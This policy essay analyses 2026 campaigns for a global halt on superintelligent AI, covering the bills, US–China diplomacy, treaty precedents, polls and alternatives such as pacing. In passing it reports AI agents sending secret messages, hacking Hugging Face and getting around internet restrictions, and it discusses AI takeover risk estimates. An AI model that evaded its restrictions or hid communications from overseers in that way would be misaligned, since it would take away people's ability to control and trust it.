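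ControlAI's recruitment seems to have slowed before the summer, probably because it had reached the most willing politicians first. It gained about eight British supporters a month up to January 2026, but at most five a month from then until early May. In September, more than 70 politicians backed an outright ban, which suggests that steady briefing was not the only cause.

The text of the British bill clearly came from the campaign. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) quotes TIME's report that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". The conservative website also repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the American bill in London. TIME's words do not support that claim, since consulting on a bill could mean suggesting a few phrases or a great deal of the text.

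RedState also objects that ControlAI is backed by Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. This connection is weak evidence that ControlAI is working for Anthropic. A critic could suspect Tallinn of wanting rules that keep out competitors, but a ban would apply to Anthropic too and would probably lower the value of his investment.

Other parts of the American bill may also come from the campaigns. Its threshold matches PauseAI's, but this is weak evidence of influence because the European Union's AI Act uses the same number. MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence partly by whether a system could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and the bill's second definition is almost the same, with disempowerment added. That similarity is harder to explain by chance, though the sponsors could have got the wording through ControlAI or from someone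 else who had read the treaty.

Sen. Bernie Sanders gives a different reason for the bill. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the OpenAI agents' secret messages and the hacking that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. It also quotes the three companies' earlier promises to stop if they could not operate safely. The incidents gave him evidence he could explain in a sentence, which no briefing about future systems could have given him. Mynet also credits the Hugging Face attack in particular with making some lawmakers more aware of the danger.

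But Sanders was already trying to slow the industry down. Earlier in 2026 he and other lawmakers had proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which ControlAI does not support because it would not deal with the risk of extinction. Sanders already wanted strong measures, and the campaign most likely gave him a more specific one to propose.

Lawmakers could have responded to the incidents without proposing a ban. In July members of both American parties sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would only require companies to keep the ability to shut down increasingly autonomous systems. A lawmaker alarmed by escaped agents might well want no more than that. Most plausibly, the incidents explain why the two superintelligence bills drew attention in September, and the campaigns explain much of why the bills proposed a ban.

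ControlAI had already written the British bill when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his resignation can't explain it. It may have helped with the letter, which politicians signed within days of his warning. Miotti probably gives his group's earlier briefings too little credit when he says that one engineer finally got lawmakers' attention, since Sobel had a bill ready and ControlAI knew whom to ask.

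Comparing countries could eventually separate the two causes. News of the Hugging Face attack spread worldwide, but the first two bills came from countries where ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers for over a year. This could be because the briefings mattered, or because ControlAI started in the countries most likely to act. The United States, home to the companies involved, also had its own reasons to respond. Canada is a better test because ControlAI has briefed about 100 lawmakers there and now campaigns for a prohibition, but none of the three companies behind the summer's incidents is Canadian.

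## Whether a global halt is politically attainable

A global halt needs at least the United States and China to agree, and President Trump has ruled out any such agreement. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Critics of the campaigns also think that the industry is worth too much money to stop and that too few voters care. Some fear that demanding a halt hurts the chances of safety measures that could pass.

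On 30 November, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want a halt, but only the first bears on whether governments could agree to one, and it assumes that China would carry on regardless. Zvi Mowshowitz read it the same way in a December reply and asked Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that "included all relevant parties". Mowshowitz suspects he would oppose even that.

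### Rivalry between the United States and China

*The Perils of Pausing AI* (Washington Free Beacon, August 2026) makes the conservative case against a halt. It says Chinese hackers have already used an openly released model against Taiwanese government websites, so no sane leader would give up advanced security tools and trust others to punish attackers. It calls the American proposals unilateral disarmament. In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues that a treaty could fail if even one capable country stayed out, because chips, money and researchers would move there. He thinks Washington has too little influence over its allies and too little leverage over China to set up such a treaty quickly.

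The Free Beacon's argument is strongest against attempts to control hacking tools that already exist. MIRI's draft would let everyone keep their current models, so neither country would give up its current defences. The charge of unilateral disarmament fits the Sanders–Casar bill, because its pause would start without a treaty, but it doesn't fit an agreement that binds both countries.

Advocates reply that a halt serves each government's own interest if superintelligence threatens its survival. A small invented example shows when that would be true. Suppose a government values a mutual halt at 0 and winning the race at 1, and thinks losing control of AI would be four times as bad as winning would be good. If p is the chance that racing ends in loss of control, racing while the other country has stopped is worth:

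(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4

This is negative when p is above 20%, so a government that believed the danger was that high would have no reason to break a halt the other side was keeping. If it thought losing control would be twenty times as bad, the threshold would fall to just under 5%. But if the other country is racing, stopping alone removes only part of the danger and gives up the prize. Above the threshold, two governments could therefore end up in either a joint halt or a race, depending on whether they trusted each other. Below it, each would cheat if it could, so the agreement would depend entirely on inspections.

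Trump's stated view seems to put him below the threshold. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi talks about cooperation much more than Trump does, but he has not endorsed a halt either. He has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, which would spread the technology more widely.

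The U.S. and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. In September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The name makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

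Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

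Advocates can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union also began with a communications link, the hotline they set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. If AI talks moved at that speed, the first limits would arrive around 2035, far too late on the advocates' own view of the danger.

### How far earlier treaties carry over

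The Free Beacon's main evidence against an AI treaty is the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when it was ratified, and four more have built the bomb since. The article mostly credits American power for restraint, because allies under American protection did not need their own bombs.

That count slightly understates the treaty's success. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and Israel had probably built its first weapon before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. North Korea is the only country to have joined and then tested a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them. The article is probably right, though, that American protection was much of the reason more countries did not build them. Nobody has proposed an equivalent for AI, and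 a promise of military defence would not protect an ally from a system that nobody controlled.

Treaties on other weapons and on the ozone layer are often more encouraging, but each had advantages that a halt would lack.

| Treaty | What helped it | How a halt would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Most members gave up weapons they did not yet have, and the five leading powers kept theirs | The two leading countries would have to stop first |
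| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Manufacturers could sell substitutes, and members restricted trade with outsiders | Existing AI is only a partial substitute for stronger AI |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | It had two main parties, and inspectors could count missiles | Inspectors would have to check what chips were doing as well as count them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Armies had found gas of limited use, and everyone knew what it did to people | Governments expect large military and economic gains from AI |

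The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best precedent for acting early. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the treaty two years later, before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole. But scientists could already measure the damage, which nobody can do for superintelligence. Violations of the treaty also release gases that can be detected in the atmosphere, and a hidden training run leaves no comparable trace. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, monitoring stations traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

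Anthropic has pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for slowing or pausing AI, according to Scientific American. The 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, with inspectors on site, but it collapsed in 2019 when the United States left after accusing Russia of breaking it. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is a much worse precedent. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

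All these treaties could also survive some cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards, and the convention is still in force. If advocates are right about superintelligence, a single successful violation of a halt could lead to human extinction. The precedents show that rivals who distrust each other can accept limits and inspectors, but not that the leading powers will give up a technology they expect to give them a decisive advantage, or that a treaty can prevent violations as reliably as this one would need to.

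### The money at stake

In March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The head of the International Monetary Fund told APEC leaders that an AI investment boom explained much of their region's growth (HeadTopics' *APEC Summit 2026* (2026)). Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* in the Russian magazine Профиль. Within days it joined a global share index, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares. Many people therefore now own a stake in the industry through their savings. Leicht expects even a ban on new data centres to cause "a crash of the AI market".

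Companies could keep earning money from their existing models during a halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a pause that would stop frontier training by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for customers. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, suspects that a pause would benefit a company with billions coming in, because it would hold back competitors.

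Present sales don't justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion, however. Investors have paid for growth, and a halt with no end date would remove much of it, so shareholders would lose heavily even if customers noticed little. Chemical companies fought limits on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, until they had replacements to sell. AI companies have no replacement that would be worth as much to them as stronger AI. This objection gives good reason to expect the industry to lobby hard against a halt. It doesn't show that the industry would win, because governments have often imposed large losses on companies when they thought public safety required it.

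### What people want and how much they care

Poll results differ depending on whether the question is about superintelligence, a pause or the speed of development. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette defined superintelligence in its survey as AI that outperforms people at almost any task, including science, strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Quinnipiac University asked about powerful AI in general, and the Egyptian site elbalad.news reports its figures in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The table also draws on the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025).

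| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Support or oppose companies building superintelligence | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac, about 1 October 2026 | Americans | Pause powerful AI until its safety can be assessed, slow it for that purpose, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
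| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| CBS News, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Slow AI or stop it | Americans want to slow it, not stop it |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered US voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |

More people oppose building superintelligence than want to pause powerful AI now, so ControlAI's demand looks more popular than PauseAI's. But a law against superintelligence has to stop work well before anyone builds it, and some of the 58% might object if they knew that.

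Support for a ban also depends on what other options a poll offers. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68% of voters supported the bill's pause and its ban on superintelligence. That is more than twice the share that chose a pause when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) similarly found in June that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safety standards instead. Opponents of a halt would certainly offer a milder alternative in a real debate, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

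The same polls suggest the public cares more about AI safety than about winning a race. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought competing with China was important, but 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead. Americans would probably accept slower progress, though fewer might if China did not slow down too.

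Public concern about AI's effect on daily life did not rise between March and October, despite the attack on Hugging Face. In March, 55% of people polled by Quinnipiac said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In the October poll, after the attack, 53% said so. People could have become more worried about catastrophe without changing their answer to this question. In October, 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival.

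Few people base their vote on the dangers of AI. On the day of the midterm elections, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, as CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports, but earlier CBS polling linked scepticism about them to the environment and local resources. A politician could satisfy those voters by having a data centre moved to another county, where frontier training would continue.

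Democrats won both houses of Congress, mostly because of inflation and corruption (Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026)). The sponsors of the superintelligence bill wanted this result, and from January their party can hold hearings and decide which bills get a vote. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Democrats also disagree about restricting AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, but when Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March, moderate Democrats called it "idiocy" and "China First", according to Leicht.

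Advocates answer that what is politically feasible can change, and the past year gives them some evidence. Even the Free Beacon says that Trump moved during the summer from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of the strongest models. The low priority voters give the issue may also matter less than it seems, because governments often act on problems that decide few people's votes, as they did on the ozone layer. But low priority also makes it easier for an industry to block a law quietly, so advocates would need either a large majority in Congress or a president who agreed with them.

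### Whether demanding a halt harms other safety measures

Leicht addresses one argument to people who already fear a catastrophe. He thinks a pause could pass only with the votes of a broad coalition against AI, whose members mostly worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those causes have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does, so he expects that lawmakers making trade-offs would keep the popular parts of the bill and drop the ones that matter most for safety, such as limits on what companies build internally.

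The treaty is the part they would be most likely to postpone, because it would take a long time to negotiate and they would want a victory before the next election. The United States would then stop alone, and AI development would restart elsewhere, perhaps under a government that cared less about safety. Leicht values the present situation, in which several private companies lead and democracies control most of the supply chain, so he thinks a bad pause could be worse than none.

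He also rejects the usual defence of radical demands, that they make moderate ones look reasonable. In March he saw no moderates offering a milder version of the pause. He expected them to condemn it instead, as an easy way to show that they were not against technology. He also doubted that an alliance of the populist left and right could ever win over 60 senators.

Events since then support part of this. The Sanders–Casar bill would begin its pause before any treaty, as Leicht predicted of such bills. But people inside the industry have proposed a milder version of the same idea. According to Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated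 AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both posted supportive messages from their official accounts. The signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than for a halt, but they accept the advocates' premise that AI research could speed up too much.

There is no evidence that the campaigns for a halt produced the letter. There is also little sign of the damage Leicht feared. Members of both parties sponsored the Kill Switch Act in the same month, and the leading companies accepted outside auditors in September. He may still be proved right if a weak pause passes and discredits the subject, but so far moderate proposals have multiplied alongside the radical ones.

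MIRI replies that asking only for what looks feasible would hide the size of the danger from the people who must decide what is feasible. If its staff believe that audits cannot prevent extinction but ask only for audits, lawmakers who grant them will think they have dealt with the problem. This is a good reason for MIRI to be honest about its whole view, but it does not require every demand to be the largest possible one, and MIRI's own off-switch proposal asks for less.

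Leicht would begin with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent assessment of the companies, and decide on stronger measures once the assessors had found specific problems. He thinks this could take months or years. His plan depends on informative warnings coming in time, so anyone who thinks they won't would find it too slow, even if it could pass easily.

### Pacing, the main alternative

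Pacing means slowing frontier development by rule or agreement without stopping it. Amodei proposed it on 12 September, after AI had begun helping to build its own successors and Hugging Face had been attacked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he suggested putting outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating the pace among democracies, and then seeking an agreement with China while denying it advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

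His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law with five principles. The law would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company, and slow frontier development as a whole. It would also limit the speed of self-improvement by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it.

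The earlier example of self-improvement can show roughly how much time such a wait would gain. It assumed two years of research at the human pace, in four equal parts, with each new system doubling the speed of research. If companies could go on using their older models while they waited, the same work would take:

| Rule | Time to complete the work |
|---|---|
| No wait | Just over 11 months |
| 14 days | 12 months |
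| 60 days | 14 months |
| 90 days | 15 months |
| 9 months | 19½ months |
| No help from AI at all | 24 months |

On these invented figures, Amodei's proposed law gains three to four months and Anthropic's own rule gains about three weeks. One advantage of a waiting period is that people who doubt that self-improvement is coming could accept it, because the rule would impose little burden if AI turned out to speed up research very little.

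AI Futures suggests the nine-month rule as one of four options for the United States. The simplest, which it sees as a stopgap, is a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models. Another would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish the results. Publishing should discourage companies from passing off ordinary development as safety work, because competitors would benefit too. The fourth would cap the risk each company could run, as judged by outside assessors. The group considers this the ideal if done well, although Westover and Sheffield, who are part of the group, think nobody can yet make such judgements reliably.

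It answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down for a while. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. Slowing down at home therefore gains about a year at most, while an agreement between countries might gain years or even decades.

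The group's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes such an agreement. It would make all AI research public, whereas MIRI would forbid much of that research. Unused chips would pile up, so the plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to prevent anyone from using them for a sudden race if the agreement collapsed.

The domestic version could still leave a large risk. In a hypothetical example, AI Futures supposes that racing ahead carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that a risk cap could keep the United States ahead of China while lowering that chance to 40%. With three companies, that is about a 1% chance per company per month. The group contrasts this with aviation, where American rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. Someone who accepted those figures would have good reason to support a slowdown, and even stronger reason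 to want a treaty.

### What the companies' own pauses show

Companies have already paused some work voluntarily. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and says it used the time to help find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

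Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. In October, the company told investors about a delay of more than a month, describing it as a business risk, before presenting it to the public as leadership on safety. It also released new models on 9 November, and smaller-scale development has continued. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At double speed, a company that stopped for six weeks could catch up to where its old pace would have taken it in another six.

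The pauses show that a leading company can stop a large training run for weeks and survive. They provide much less evidence about a halt lasting years, and none about whether a company would stop if its competitors did not.

### Step or substitute

In June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. This is compatible with Amodei's November rejection of a pause, because a company can want the option without wanting anyone to use it yet. MIRI's off-switch would require much the same preparation. Evaluators inside companies and audits of computing power would help to slow development or to stop it, so pacing development could be a step towards a halt.

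Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate" and treats Amodei's five principles as a minimum. He supports the independent audits and the evaluators, and agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws. But he doubts the rules would have any force. A company could meet the requirement for a risk report without taking it seriously, and he says the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

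The three groups' existing positions suggest they would answer differently. PauseAI's leaders have said they would support a better way of gaining time than a pause if one emerged, and AI Futures' temporary stop is close to what they already want. They could accept it as a first step, but PauseAI's own proposal rejects relying on tests alone. ControlAI would probably see a waiting period as a substitute. Its *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems at all. MIRI believes only a worldwide shutdown will prevent disaster, so it could welcome the auditors while denying that slower development is safe.

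A law limiting the pace of AI development would be a step towards a halt if it let officials tighten the limits and, if necessary, stop the work. If lawmakers treated a completed audit or an expired waiting period as permission to continue, the law would instead take the place of a halt. Under a 90-day wait alone, a company could still legally build superintelligence a few months later.
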